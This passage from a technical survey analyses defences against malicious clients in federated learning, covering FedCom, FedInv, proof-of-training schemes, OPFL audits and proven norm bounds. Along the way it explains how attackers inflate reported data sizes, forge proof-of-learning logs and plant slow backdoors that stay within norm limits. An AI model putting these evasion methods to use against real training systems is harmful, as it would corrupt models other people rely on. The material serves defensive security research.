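Like FedAvg, FedCom doesn't verify the dataset sizes that clients report. Suppose ten clients remain after filtering, nine of them report 500 examples each, and the tenth is an attacker that reports 5,000. The attacker's model then gets 5,000/9,500, or about 53%, of the weight in the new model. The aggregator could count the samples in each client's summary instead, but a client can add extra samples to its summary as easily as it can inflate its reported size.

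Robust aggregation does not remove this weakness. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) let one client claim 10 million examples in a digit-recognition experiment where the 100 clients actually held 60,000 in total. Accuracy collapsed under the weighted mean, and under the weighted median and trimmed mean, which are meant to resist outliers. A weighted median picks the value at which half the total weight has accumulated, so a client with more than half the weight always supplies that value.

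Ignoring the reported sizes altogether is safe, but Portnoy and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy even without an attack, especially with the median. They propose capping reported sizes at the highest value that keeps the largest clients' combined weight within a chosen limit. Suppose nine clients have 100 examples each and a tenth claims 10 million. If the largest 10% of clients may hold at most 30% of the weight, the cap is 385, since 385 out of 1,285 is just under 30%. In their experiments, this rule did about as well as the true weights when every client was honest. Combined with a robust mean, it also worked well when 10% of clients were malicious.

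A cap cannot detect a false data size within the normal range, however. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) gave honest clients 2,500 images each and attackers only 100, and had the attackers claim as many as everyone else. The attackers otherwise behaved honestly, training on real images with correct labels. With eight such clients among 20, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by about 20%, while label flipping and reversed updates lowered it by only 2% to 5%. Multi-Krum selects updates that are close to one another and cannot detect that some of them are based on very little data.

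An attacker can also exaggerate the amount of its data only moderately. *UA-FedRec* (2022), an attack on news recommendation, sets the claimed size at up to four standard deviations above the average. In one of its datasets, the average client has 3.14 examples, with a standard deviation of 3.00, so an attacker can claim 15, which is nearly five times the average but well below the 62 examples of the largest honest client.

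The aggregator might instead estimate the size of a client's dataset from its update. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. Each training step moves the parameters by the learning rate times a gradient, so dividing the total movement by the length of a typical step gives the number of steps, and multiplying by the batch size gives the number of examples. Because gradients are vectors that partly cancel, a small additional network learns a correction factor. When one client tripled its reported size, FedAvg lost 2.58% accuracy on a standard image dataset, and three other algorithms lost between 3.2% and 3.8%. With the estimate, accuracy stayed nearly the same as with honest reports. But the client itself computes the correction factor and the average gradient. The server compares the factor with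 values it has learned to expect, but in the test the client lied about its size and reported these other quantities honestly.

None of FedCom's experiments includes a client that misreports how much data it has, so the robustness results cover only attackers who lie about their data but report its size truthfully.

### FedInv: inferring the data from the update

*FedInv* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) came a year after FedCom and shares four of FedCom's five authors. It still compares clients with one another but no longer asks them to describe their data. Instead, the server works backwards from each update to an artificial "dummy" dataset that could have produced it.

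The method adapts Deep Leakage from Gradients, a privacy attack by Zhu and Han. The attack starts from random data, computes the gradient that the current model would have on it, and adjusts the data until this gradient matches the one the client sent. In FedInv the client sends the result of many training steps, so the server divides the change in the parameters by the number of steps. With $E$ passes over $n_k$ examples in batches of $B$, that number is $E n_k / B$. The server draws labels $y'$ at random, keeps them fixed, and looks for inputs $x'$ that minimise

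$$\left\| \nabla_w\, \ell(x', y'; w_t) \;-\; s^{t}\,\frac{w^{k}_{t+1}-w_t}{E\,n_k/B} \right\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The factor $s^t$ grows from round to round because updates shrink as the model converges, and without it the clients would become hard to tell apart. As printed, the formula leaves out the learning rate and the minus sign that turn a gradient into an update. All clients get the same treatment, so the server can still compare them, but the dummy data need not resemble anything real.

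The server then measures the Wasserstein distance between every pair of dummy datasets, one label and one feature at a time. This accounts for how images and labels go together, which FedCom's data credit ignores. The server splits each client's distances into two groups around two medians and adds up the distances in the group with more members to get the client's score. In the paper's example with four clients, the first is at distances 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5 from the others, so the server keeps 1.2 and 1.3, and the score is 2.5. The next two clients score 2.7 and 2.8. The fourth is at distances 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8, so the server keeps the upper two, and the score is 5.5. The server then splits the four scores in the same way and drops the fourth client.

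Keeping the larger group of distances makes it harder for attackers to lower one another's scores. If eight of 20 clients are similar attackers, each is close to the other seven and far from the twelve honest clients. The twelve large distances form the larger group, so the attacker's score is high. An honest client that resembles the other honest ones is close to eleven clients and far from eight, so its small distances are kept and its score is low.

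### FedInv's results with 40% malicious clients

The main tests again had 20 clients, eight of them malicious, on strongly non-IID data. The table gives the results for handwritten digits. The first four rows show accuracy with a convolutional network (higher is better), and the last two show how often a backdoor trigger worked (lower is better). "Loss-based rejection" ranks updates by how much they improve the model on clean validation data held by the server. FedInv does not need this data.

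| Attack | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | Loss-based rejection | FedInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.00% | 94.00% | 94.12% | 94.11% |
| Label flipping | 16.34% | 68.00% | 94.42% | 93.47% |
| Back-gradient | 83.2% | 93.65% | 93.78% | 94.21% |
| Krum attack | 0.00% | 0.09% | 93.07% | 94.00% |
| Backdoor by data poisoning | 94.94% | 99.84% | 93.23% | 0.07% |
| Scaled backdoor update | 91.14% | 47.25% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

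Under untargeted attacks, FedInv is about as accurate as loss-based rejection, even though loss-based rejection uses clean validation data and FedInv does not. Across all four combinations of model and dataset, loss-based rejection scores higher in 10 of 16 cases, and the two never differ by more than 1.4 percentage points. These results do not support the FedInv paper's claim that its accuracy under these attacks is consistently better than that of the other schemes. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0% for one baseline under random noise, which is odd because guessing would get one digit in ten right.

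FedInv's advantage is clearest against the data-poisoning backdoor. Only 8% of the samples in each malicious batch carried the trigger. The backdoored models did well on clean validation data, so loss-based rejection failed to reject them and the trigger worked 93% of the time. Under FedInv, the trigger almost never worked. FedInv therefore partly solves the problem that FedCom left unsolved.

FedInv's experiments also included a version of the decoy trick, in which some malicious clients sent noise to draw suspicion while the rest planted the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues report that FedInv withstood every mix of the two that they tried. In the other tests, no attacker tailored its update to the defence, for instance by looking for a harmful update whose dummy data appear ordinary.

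### What the inference removes

Under FedInv, clients make no statement about the content of their data, so they cannot commit to one dataset and train on another. This rules out the fake commitment attack in its original form. A decoy also has to misbehave in its update, whereas under FedCom it could send a harmless update with an absurd summary.

In return, FedInv gives up FedCom's ability to look for contradictions between two sources of information about each client. FedInv derives dummy data from a client's update, so the data fit that update by construction, and FedInv can only compare them with other clients' dummy data. If an honest client's data look unlike most clients' data, nothing in its update can show that it is honest.

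The server also still relies on clients to declare $E$, $B$ and $n_k$. It uses all three to count the training steps, and it weights the surviving updates by $n_k$. A client with 300 examples that makes ten passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps. If it claims 3,000 examples, the server divides its update by 3,000 and infers the dummy data from a gradient a tenth of the true size. If the update survives, it also gets ten times the weight it should. The FedInv experiments do not test this lie either.

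### The price in privacy

FedInv reconstructs clients' data with an adapted privacy attack, which raises the objection that the defence could itself expose private data. The FedInv paper responds with a figure in which dummy images, after 700 optimisation steps, look like noise next to the originals. This shows that FedInv's own procedure, which uses random labels, produces nothing a person can recognise. But the server holds the raw updates and could run a stronger procedure on them.

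How much private data a server could recover from gradients depends on the setting. The survey *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge, 2024) confirms that a curious server can reconstruct such data, but concludes that these attacks are fragile under practical training conditions and easy to defend against. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) rates optimisation-based attacks, the family that FedInv adapts, as the most practical but poor in performance.

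More recent results are less reassuring. The attack in *No More Guessing* (2026) uses a special layer of 1,000 neurons in the model. It perfectly reconstructed at least a quarter of a client's 1,024 income records after 30 rounds, and more than half in most settings. More local training made the attack less accurate but did not stop it. The result does not carry over directly to FedInv's images because these records were rows of a table, but hospitals and banks hold a great deal of data in tables.

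The usual protection is to hide individual updates from the server. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) tested Deep Leakage from Gradients and two related attacks on unprotected and protected models. All three recovered images well from the unprotected models, but Deep Leakage from Gradients recovered nothing useful from a protected model even after 1,000 iterations. FedInv needs unprotected models because it inverts one client's update at a time. FedCom's training credit also requires each client's unprotected model, so neither scheme works with ordinary secure aggregation. FedCom's clients also hand over their averaged samples.

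FedCom and FedInv appear to have no published independent tests, and largely the same people ran the experiments supporting both. Later research has made the comparison more private. *Private Wasserstein Distance* (2024) describes how an attacker could infer a client's data distribution from the intermediate results of an earlier protocol, FedWad, and proposes a method that never computes those results. With such a protocol, an aggregator could learn how different two clients' datasets are without receiving a summary of either, but a client could still run the protocol on data it never trained on.

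## The case for proving that an update came from the committed data

A proof of training can stop a client from describing one dataset and training on another, which a scheme that compares clients' descriptions of their data cannot do. The client makes a binding cryptographic commitment to its data and later proves that its update is exactly what the prescribed training produces from that data. This defeats the fake commitment attack, because an attacker that commits to clean scans and trains on relabelled ones cannot produce a valid proof.

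This check compares each client's update only with that client's own commitment, so it works no matter how unusual the client's data is or how many other clients are malicious. A hospital with rare patients passes as easily as any other. The check also rejects the backdoored update that FedCom's training credit would accept, because training on the committed clean data does not produce that update.

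### What the proof states

*ZKBoost* writes the claim as a relation between public and secret values. Adapted to one round of federated learning, the public values are the commitment $C_D$, the current model $w_t$ and the update $u$. The client proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and a random number $\rho$ such that

$$C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D;\rho) \quad\text{and}\quad u = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D).$$

Suppose a client has committed to a clean dataset $D$ but sends an update $u'$ that training on $D$ does not produce. If the verifier accepts its proof, soundness implies that the client knows some dataset $D'$ that opens $C_D$ and produces $u'$ when trained on. $D'$ must differ from $D$, so the client would know two different openings of $C_D$, which binding rules out. The same argument applies whatever $D$ contains.

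The argument requires that training on $D$ has only one possible result. Ordinary training shuffles the examples, and a client that picks the order could try thousands of orders and send whichever result suits it best. The protocol therefore has to fix the order and every other random choice in advance.

An invented dataset can satisfy both conditions, so soundness does not make the data genuine. ZKBoost also checks that every label is 0 or 1, but a flipped label passes this check. *ZKBoost* suggests adding proofs about the data, for instance that every record comes from an approved source such as a census. That would stop a client from inventing records if someone trustworthy has approved the genuine ones, but there is no list of approved records for the photographs on a phone.

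The same limit applies to the size of the dataset. A proof can show that the committed dataset holds 400 scans, so a client can no longer just report a false number. But a clinic with 40 scans can commit to ten copies of each, and its proof will be valid. An attacker might also search for data that would produce the update it wants, so the proof may constrain the attacker less than it seems to.

### Replaying saved checkpoints

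*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first practical scheme for checking the training of deep networks, without using zero-knowledge proofs. The trainer saves the model's parameters every $k$ steps and records which examples went into each batch, a digest of those examples and the training settings. A verifier checks this log by loading a saved checkpoint, repeating the next $k$ steps and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two don't match exactly, because graphics processors round and order their sums differently, so the verifier accepts any difference below a threshold $\delta$.

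Repeating the whole training would double the computation. The verifier therefore checks only the $Q$ largest changes in each pass over the data, assuming that forged logs contain suspiciously large ones.

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. One was proving ownership of a stolen model, and the other was distributing training across untrusted workers. In the second case the model's owner hands out the data, so it has nothing to hide from itself. For private data, the trainer can publish only the digests and reveal examples when the verifier asks for them. With $S$ steps per pass and $E$ passes, the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see is

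$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}.$$

With 100 steps per pass, checkpoints every 5 steps, 2 checks per pass and 10 passes, a federated client would reveal 65% of its data, and so lose most of the privacy that federated learning is supposed to give it.

A forger can also exploit the tolerance. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the forger wants a log that leads from 0 to 10. It writes down checkpoints at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, and alters the training examples until training on them barely moves the parameter. A verifier that repeats the training from 0.05 ends up at about 0.05. The logged checkpoint is 0.10, but the difference is within the tolerance. After 200 such entries the log reaches 10, although no training has taken place.

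Zhang and colleagues devised this attack. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), most of whom also worked on the original scheme, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it worked only with loose settings. Zhang and colleagues had set checkpoints 100 steps apart and allowed a 10% difference. On the same image dataset, the attack failed with checkpoints 10 steps apart and a 1% difference allowed. But Fang and colleagues then built attacks that need less computation and work across settings. They also showed that attackers who know how the verifier selects updates can steer it towards updates they choose. They concluded that nobody can make such a scheme provably robust without a better theory of how noise affects training, and they suggested commitments, including one to the dataset, as a promising direction.

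Proof-of-learning's definition of security also does not suit poisoning, because it counts a forgery as a success only if the forgery takes less computation than honest training. That makes sense for a thief who wants to claim somebody else's model without doing the computation to train it, but a poisoner may be willing to use more computation than an honest client would.

### Proving the training in zero knowledge

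Zero-knowledge proofs of training remove both the tolerance and the need to reveal data. They do the training arithmetic in whole numbers, so there is exactly one right answer, and the verifier checks a proof instead of repeating the steps. The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen. For an image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 examples, the prover needs 22 minutes per training step. Verification takes 103 milliseconds and the proof is 1.36 megabytes, regardless of the number of steps. This suits an aggregator with many clients to check, but proving is slow for the clients. A client with 600 examples takes 38 steps to go through them once, so proving a single round would take it about 14 hours.

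Other designs produce proofs far faster. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, and batches of 64. At that rate the same client would need about ten seconds. This is not a direct comparison, because the networks differ, zkDL runs on graphics processors, and Kaizen also compresses the proofs for all steps into one. But the figures do show that proving time depends heavily on how the proof is built. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that any system that proves every step must do work in proportion to the number of steps, so they propose a different approach.

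ZKBoost handles decision trees, which banks and hospitals often prefer for data in tables. It saves work by checking the finished trees instead of repeating their construction. Proving 100 trees still took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network, and the prover and verifier exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes. The proof covers ordinary training by one party, so these figures give an idea of the time and communication needed, but the method isn't ready for use with FedAvg.

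*ZKBoost* also identifies a weakness in earlier proofs of training, which compute modulo a large prime $p$ and let a cheating prover exploit the wrap-around. To prove that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with remainder 1, an honest prover shows that $7 = 3 \cdot 2 + 1$. If $p$ is 101, a cheating prover can pass off 54 as the quotient by showing that $7 = 54 \cdot 2 + 0$, because 108 and 7 are equal modulo 101. ZKBoost prevents this by also requiring a proof that the quotient is at most $p/2$ rounded down, which is 50 in this example. Without such range checks, a verifier could accept a model that the training algorithm never produced. The guarantee against fake commitments therefore holds only if the proof system encodes every operation correctly.

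### How OPFL audits a client

OPFL, by Su and colleagues, also relies on replay, but a committee of verifiers does it in secure multi-party computation, which keeps the data hidden from them. They replay only a random sample of the steps. The protocol runs as follows:

1. Before training, the client puts its batches in order and hashes each one together with a fresh random number. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. This digest, the Merkle root, commits the client to all its batches. To open one of 1,000 batches later, the client needs only that batch, its random number and ten other hashes.
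2. The client publishes the root and locks a deposit, for instance on a blockchain.
3. In round $t$, the client computes a gradient from the current model and batch $t$, and publishes a commitment to the gradient.
4. It splits the gradient into shares, one for each committee member. With arithmetic modulo 101, for example, it could split the number 7 into 20, 45 and 43, which add up to 108. No share reveals anything about the 7 on its own.
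5. The committee checks that the shared gradient matches the published commitment. It does this for every client in every round.
6. Only now does the protocol draw the audits at random. An audited client also shares the batch. The committee checks the batch against the Merkle root, recomputes the gradient and compares it with the client's.
7. The committee passes the shares of every accepted gradient on for aggregation. The client never submits its gradient a second time, so it cannot pass the audit with one gradient and contribute another.

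The order of these steps is essential. If a client knew in advance that the committee would audit it in round 40, it could behave honestly in that round and cheat in all the others.

OPFL has an advantage over FedCom and FedInv because the aggregator sees neither the updates nor any description of the data, but clients have to trust the committee. The implementation uses three parties and assumes they all follow the protocol. It also assumes that each client takes one gradient step per round. Su and colleagues say that OPFL can cover the several local steps of FedAvg if the client also commits to every intermediate state.

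### Setting the tolerance

To set OPFL's tolerance, Su and colleagues compute 100 honest training steps both in secure computation and on a graphics processor, and record the difference for every entry of the gradient. They then take the median, the 90th percentile, some twenty other percentiles and the maximum of these differences. The limit for each statistic is its highest value across the 100 steps, multiplied by a safety factor between 3 and 6. They set similar limits for differences relative to the size of each entry.

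Using many limits makes the tolerance tighter. Suppose honest differences are usually around 0.00001 but reach 0.001 in a few entries. If the only limit were on the largest difference, an attacker could shift every entry by 0.001. A limit on the median prevents this, because at least half the entries have to stay within a few times 0.00001.

The limits come from measurement rather than proof, so they could be too tight for honest clients. When the calibration used only 20 steps, OPFL rejected 32.4% of honest steps on a language model whose input texts were twice as long as those used in calibration. With 100 calibration steps, it rejected none, including on another dataset and another type of GPU.

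### What the attack tests covered

Besides flipped labels, Su and colleagues tested gradients that the attacker had reversed, scaled up or reused from an earlier round. All of these differ from the correct gradient by far more than rounding error, and OPFL rejected them all.

A harder test used an attacker that knew the limits and searched for a harmful change within them. The change ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the gradient's length, and an attack succeeded if the altered gradient passed the check and made the model get a prediction wrong that it had previously got right. No attack succeeded against OPFL. On the image classifier, rules that only limit an update's size or its distance from a reference let through between 89.5% and 99.5% of the attacks at their weakest point. Those rules don't have access to the client's data, so they cannot compare an update with the correct gradient.

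Some of OPFL's zeros are weak evidence that its check works. On the larger of the two language models, changes up to the full length of the gradient never flipped a prediction even without a defence, so only the three largest attack sizes tested the check. Each attack also lasted a single step. An attacker could push in the same direction in every round and stay just inside the tolerance each time, like the forger with the 200 small steps. The amounts would be close to rounding error, so the effect may be negligible, but the experiments did not measure it.

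The label-flipping test was a fake commitment attack, because the committed batches held the original labels. Su and colleagues do not say so when they describe the attack, but if the batches had held the flipped labels, a replay would have matched the attacker's gradient and the check would have accepted it.

All these tests also assume that the committee audits every attacked step. They measure how well an audit works, but protection in practice depends on how often the committee audits.

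### What a 1% audit rate saves

Su and colleagues report that OPFL with a 1% audit rate is 98.6 times faster than replaying every gradient in secure computation and 625.5 times faster than ZKSL, a recent scheme based on zero-knowledge proofs. The comparison uses a small image classifier with about 62,000 parameters, five clients and 1,000 rounds, for a total of 5,000 gradients. Replaying all of them takes 1,920 seconds, while OPFL takes 19.5 seconds.

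Almost the whole 98.6-fold gain comes from skipping 99% of the replays. Without skipping, secure computation is only about 6.4 times faster than ZKSL, which accounts for the rest of the 625.5-fold speedup. That factor is rough, because the ZKSL times are extrapolated from its paper and come from different hardware. The times also leave out communication, commitments and calibration. ZKSL's 12,190 seconds cover a proof for every gradient, while OPFL checks about 50 of the 5,000. An aggregator could also request zero-knowledge proofs for a random 1% of gradients and avoid most of the proving time in the same way.

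The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many bad updates it sends. If each round has an independent audit probability $p$, the chance of at least one audit in 100 bad rounds is

$$1 - (1-p)^{100}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ this is about 63%. The table compares the three audit rates that Su and colleagues considered. The fourth column assumes that the aggregator expels a client after its first failed audit, and counts all 100 updates as accepted if none is audited.

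| Audit rate | First bad update gets in | At least one of 100 caught | Average number of bad updates accepted | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | 9 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 95% | 99.4% | 19 | 1.12 |
| 1% | 99% | 63% | 63 | 1.76 |

Random audits therefore work well against a client that has to cheat many times but poorly against one that needs to cheat only once. This matters for poisoning because, as Blanchard and colleagues showed, one malicious update can move the model anywhere under a plain average. At a 1% audit rate, that update is accepted without an audit 99% of the time. Limiting the size of every update would reduce the damage that one unaudited update can do.

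### What deposits add

A client that fails an audit loses its deposit. This cannot undo the bad updates that got in earlier, but it can make cheating unprofitable. Su and colleagues calculate the deposit for a lazy client that skips the training in 100 of 1,000 rounds. The computation it saves is worth one unit. They also allow for a 1% chance that an honest client fails an audit by mistake at some point, and they add a margin of 10%:

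$$\text{deposit} = \frac{1.1}{\Pr[\text{caught}] - 0.01}.$$

At a 1% audit rate, the deposit is 1.1/(0.634 − 0.01), or 1.76 units. Cutting the number of audits to a tenth raises the deposit by only 59%, so rare audits look attractive.

The calculation changes for a client that poisons only one round. Suppose a successful backdoor is worth $G$ to the attacker. The backdoor gets in with probability 0.99, and the attacker loses the deposit with probability 0.01, so the deposit must exceed $99G$ even if honest clients never fail an audit. With the 1% allowance for mistakes, no deposit is large enough under the formula, because the single bad round leads to an audit with probability 0.01 and the difference in the denominator is zero. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, since a poisoner can also fail an audit by mistake in its other rounds, but a deposit can hardly deter a client that is barely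 more likely to lose it than an honest client is.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may bring benefits beyond saved computation, and that these are hard to quantify. They say they use their figures to illustrate a trade-off, not to recommend a deposit. Deposits also require participants that can put up money. A group of banks could do so, but phone users would probably not lock up funds to help train a keyboard model.

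### The claim that flipped labels fail the proof

Su and colleagues explicitly leave data poisoning to other defences, but Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025) claim in *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* that a zero-knowledge proof can catch it. In their system, zkFed, a drone collects encrypted updates from devices on the ground. In their experiment, one client starts training on flipped labels in round 20, for example by labelling 2s as 7s. They say that its update fails the proof and that the cryptography guarantees the rejection.

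The algorithm in the paper does not support this. Each client trains a model, encrypts its weights $w_i$ as $g^{w_i} h^{s_i}$ with a random $s_i$, signs the result and sends it to the drone. The drone multiplies the encrypted weights together, which yields an encryption of their sum:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(w) = \prod_i \mathrm{Enc}(w_i).$$

The drone then produces a proof that this product is correct, and the clients verify the proof. Another passage in the paper describes the clients as provers, but in the algorithm they have nothing to prove, and only the drone receives the key for making proofs.

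This kind of verifiable aggregation protects only against a dishonest aggregator, because the proved statement does not cover the training data, the labels or the training itself. If two honest clients send weights of 3 and 5 and a poisoner sends −36, the drone correctly computes an encryption of their sum, −28, and its proof is valid.

The reported times are consistent with this interpretation. The drone needs about 1.5 milliseconds per proof for a model with 230,000 parameters. Proofs of training for neural networks take from just under a second to many minutes per step, though those models are larger.

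The experiment is also inconclusive. The model reached 92% accuracy on handwritten digits with zkFed, compared with about 80% without it. But accuracy with zkFed dropped sharply in round 20, which Al Zami and colleagues interpret as the moment when the system rejected the poisoned update. A rejected update never reaches the model, so the model should lose at most one client's contribution. The published algorithm also contains no step that would remove the poisoned update, so the higher accuracy is unexplained.

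A scheme could make the claim true by requiring two things that zkFed does not: the client would have to commit to the correct labels before training and prove that its update came from training on them. The table shows how each kind of proof handles a client that trains on flipped labels.

| Labels the client committed to | Proof that the sum is correct (zkFed) | Proof of training, or an audited replay |
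|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Accepts | Rejects |
| Flipped labels | Accepts | Accepts |
| None before training | Accepts | Accepts, because the client can commit to the flipped labels afterwards |

Committing to the correct labels beforehand is therefore necessary for the claim but not sufficient. zkFed would still accept the poisoned update, because its proof does not refer to the committed labels.

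A scheme's name can also mislead. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, call their method "Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training", but a client proves that its finished model reaches a stated accuracy on a test set. A backdoored model that does well on ordinary examples can pass. In *ZORRO*, by Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025), clients prove that they ran a prescribed backdoor check on their own part of a shared model, whatever data they trained it on.

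## The case for limiting the update and leaving the data unchecked

An aggregator can also leave the data unchecked and limit the effect of any accepted update on the model. No protocol can certify that a client's data are genuine, and a 1% audit rate misses a single bad update 99% of the time. A limit helps in both situations because the aggregator applies it to the submitted parameters in the same way, whether the attacker used an honest commitment, a fake commitment or invented numbers.

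The check also requires little of honest clients. A hospital with unusual patients does not have to justify its labels or describe its data, as long as its update has an ordinary length. The client proves only a fact about that length, whereas a proof of training covers every step of the computation that produced the update.

### How far a limited update can move the average

The usual measure of length is the $L_2$ norm, $\|u\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2}$ for an update with $d$ parameters. Suppose the aggregator accepts $n$ updates, weights them equally and requires each norm to be at most $B$. If a set $M$ of $f$ clients is malicious, their combined contribution to the average satisfies

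$$\Big\| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in M} u_i \Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in M} \|u_i\| \;\le\; \frac{fB}{n}.$$

The first step holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together.

In the earlier example with three clients, the honest ones sent 2 and 4, and the attacker sent −36 to drag the average to −10. With $B = 5$, the lowest value the attacker can send is −5, and the average is (2 + 4 − 5)/3, or about 0.33. The attacker contributes −5/3 to the average, which equals the limit $fB/n$ in size.

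Without the attacker, the average would have been 3, so it has still moved by 2.67. This is more than $fB/n$ because the malicious update also reduces the weight on the honest ones. If $h$ is the honest average and $a$ the malicious average, the result shifts by $\frac{f}{n}(a-h)$, whose length can reach $2fB/n$.

The bound assumes equal weights. Under FedAvg, the fraction $f/n$ becomes the malicious clients' share of the reported examples. The attacker that claimed 5,000 examples among nine clients with 500 each could contribute $0.53B$ instead of $0.1B$. The bound also covers only a single round. With a tenth of the clients malicious and $B = 1$, the contribution is at most 0.1 per round, but it can add up to 5 over 50 rounds if the attackers always push in the same direction.

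### Why a small update can still carry a backdoor

A norm bound restricts the length of an update but not its direction. In a linear image classifier with one weight per pixel, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image, honest clients never change its weight. Attackers that put their whole update on this weight can raise it by 0.1 per round in the setting above. If a white corner changes the prediction once the weight reaches 3, the backdoor works after 30 rounds, and predictions on clean images do not change.

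Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFL*, acknowledge this weakness, although their system relies on norm bounds. They cite earlier work on "tail" backdoors, which make a model misclassify rare kinds of input. Such a backdoor stayed effective for a long time despite a norm bound, and a strong attacker could keep influencing the model by periodically weakening its attack.

A norm bound is more useful against an attacker who wants to succeed quickly. If $B$ is close to the length of an ordinary update, an attacker using Bagdasaryan and colleagues' scaled backdoor method can no longer scale up its update and has to spread the attack over more rounds or more clients.

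### Proving a norm bound

An aggregator that sees every update can simply compute its length. Where secure aggregation hides the updates, the client has to prove that its update is short enough:

1. The client rounds its parameters to whole numbers $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and publishes a Pedersen commitment to each.
2. It also commits to the squares $u_1^2, \dots, u_d^2$ and proves in zero knowledge that each of these commitments contains the right square.
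3. The verifier adds up the commitments to the squares, which gives a commitment to $\|u\|^2$.
4. The client proves that $B^2 - \|u\|^2$ lies between 0 and $B^2$.

For $u = (3, 4)$ and $B = 6$, the client proves that the hidden number 36 − 25 = 11 is in this range.

These steps alone leave the same wrap-around loophole as in VeriFL. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) passes as having length zero because its squared norm is 0. The client must therefore also prove that each parameter is small. If neither parameter exceeds 6 in size, their squares add up to at most 72 and cannot wrap around. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit both the norm and the size of each parameter.

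An $L_\infty$ bound limits each parameter separately. Proving it takes less computation than proving an $L_2$ bound because it needs no squares, but it restricts the whole update far less. If each of a million parameters can be as large as $b$, the $L_2$ norm can reach $b\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or $1{,}000b$.

### Making the proofs affordable

*RoFL* (2021) supports both kinds of bound. It uses Bulletproofs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are efficient for ranges and grow only logarithmically with the size of the statement. The $L_2$ bound adds considerable overhead, because clients must also commit to the squares and prove ranges for them. *EIFFeL* (2021) is more general, and lets the server enforce any integrity check on updates it cannot see. With 100 clients, 10% of them poisoning, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per iteration.

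In both systems the cost grows with the number of parameters. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presented a faster alternative called RiseFL and compared all three with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters:

| System | Time per client | Server time | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
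| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

EIFFeL is slow for clients because every client checks every other client's proof. Its code was not public, so Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version, which may be slower than the original.

RiseFL saves time by estimating the length of an update instead of computing it exactly. The server and the clients generate $k$ random vectors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, with entries from a standard normal distribution. The inner product $\langle a_t, u \rangle$ is then a normally distributed number with variance $\|u\|^2$, so the sum

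$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle a_t, u \rangle^2$$

is $k\|u\|^2$ on average. The client proves that this sum is below a threshold. For a model with a million parameters and $k = 1{,}000$, it needs range proofs for a thousand inner products instead of a million parameters.

The client must commit to its update before it learns the random vectors. Otherwise it could choose an update at right angles to all of them, and the sum would be zero however long the update was. The server must not choose the vectors freely, because a vector with a single non-zero entry could reveal information about one parameter. RiseFL therefore derives them from a hash of the server's random number and all the clients' public keys.

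The estimate makes the bound slightly loose. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold high enough that an honest client within the bound fails with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. With $k = 1{,}000$, an update of length $1.2B$ then very likely passes too, while one of length $1.4B$ almost certainly fails. The expected damage, which is an update's length multiplied by its chance of passing, is at most $1.24B$ with $k = 1{,}000$ and $1.08B$ with $k = 9{,}000$. With $k = 1{,}000$, the limit on the expected malicious contribution therefore rises from $fB/n$ to $1.24fB/n$, a small increase given the time saved.

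For a million parameters, a RiseFL client needs 79 seconds, 48 of them for the commitments. RoFL and EIFFeL ran out of memory at that size on the same 16 GB machine.

### AlphaFL: a hidden bound and two servers

AlphaFL avoids client-side zero-knowledge proofs by splitting each update between two servers, neither of which can read it alone. The servers use secure computation to calculate the norms together. They set the bound to the round's average norm and keep both the bound and the result of each check secret. To hide the results, they multiply each update by a hidden 1 or 0 before adding the updates up. If attackers could see whether they had passed, they could vary the norms of their updates and work out the bound by trial and error.

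With four clients and 818,000 parameters, a round of AlphaFL takes 6.3 seconds, compared with more than 28,000 seconds for RoFL. The 6.3-second figure assumes that a malicious server does not collude with malicious clients. Protecting against such collusion raises the time to 96 seconds and the data sent from 2.6 to 108 gigabytes. The AlphaFL times exclude a preparation phase that the servers can run in advance. Jiang and colleagues measured only running time and data sent, and cite RoFL's experiments as evidence that norm bounds limit poisoning.

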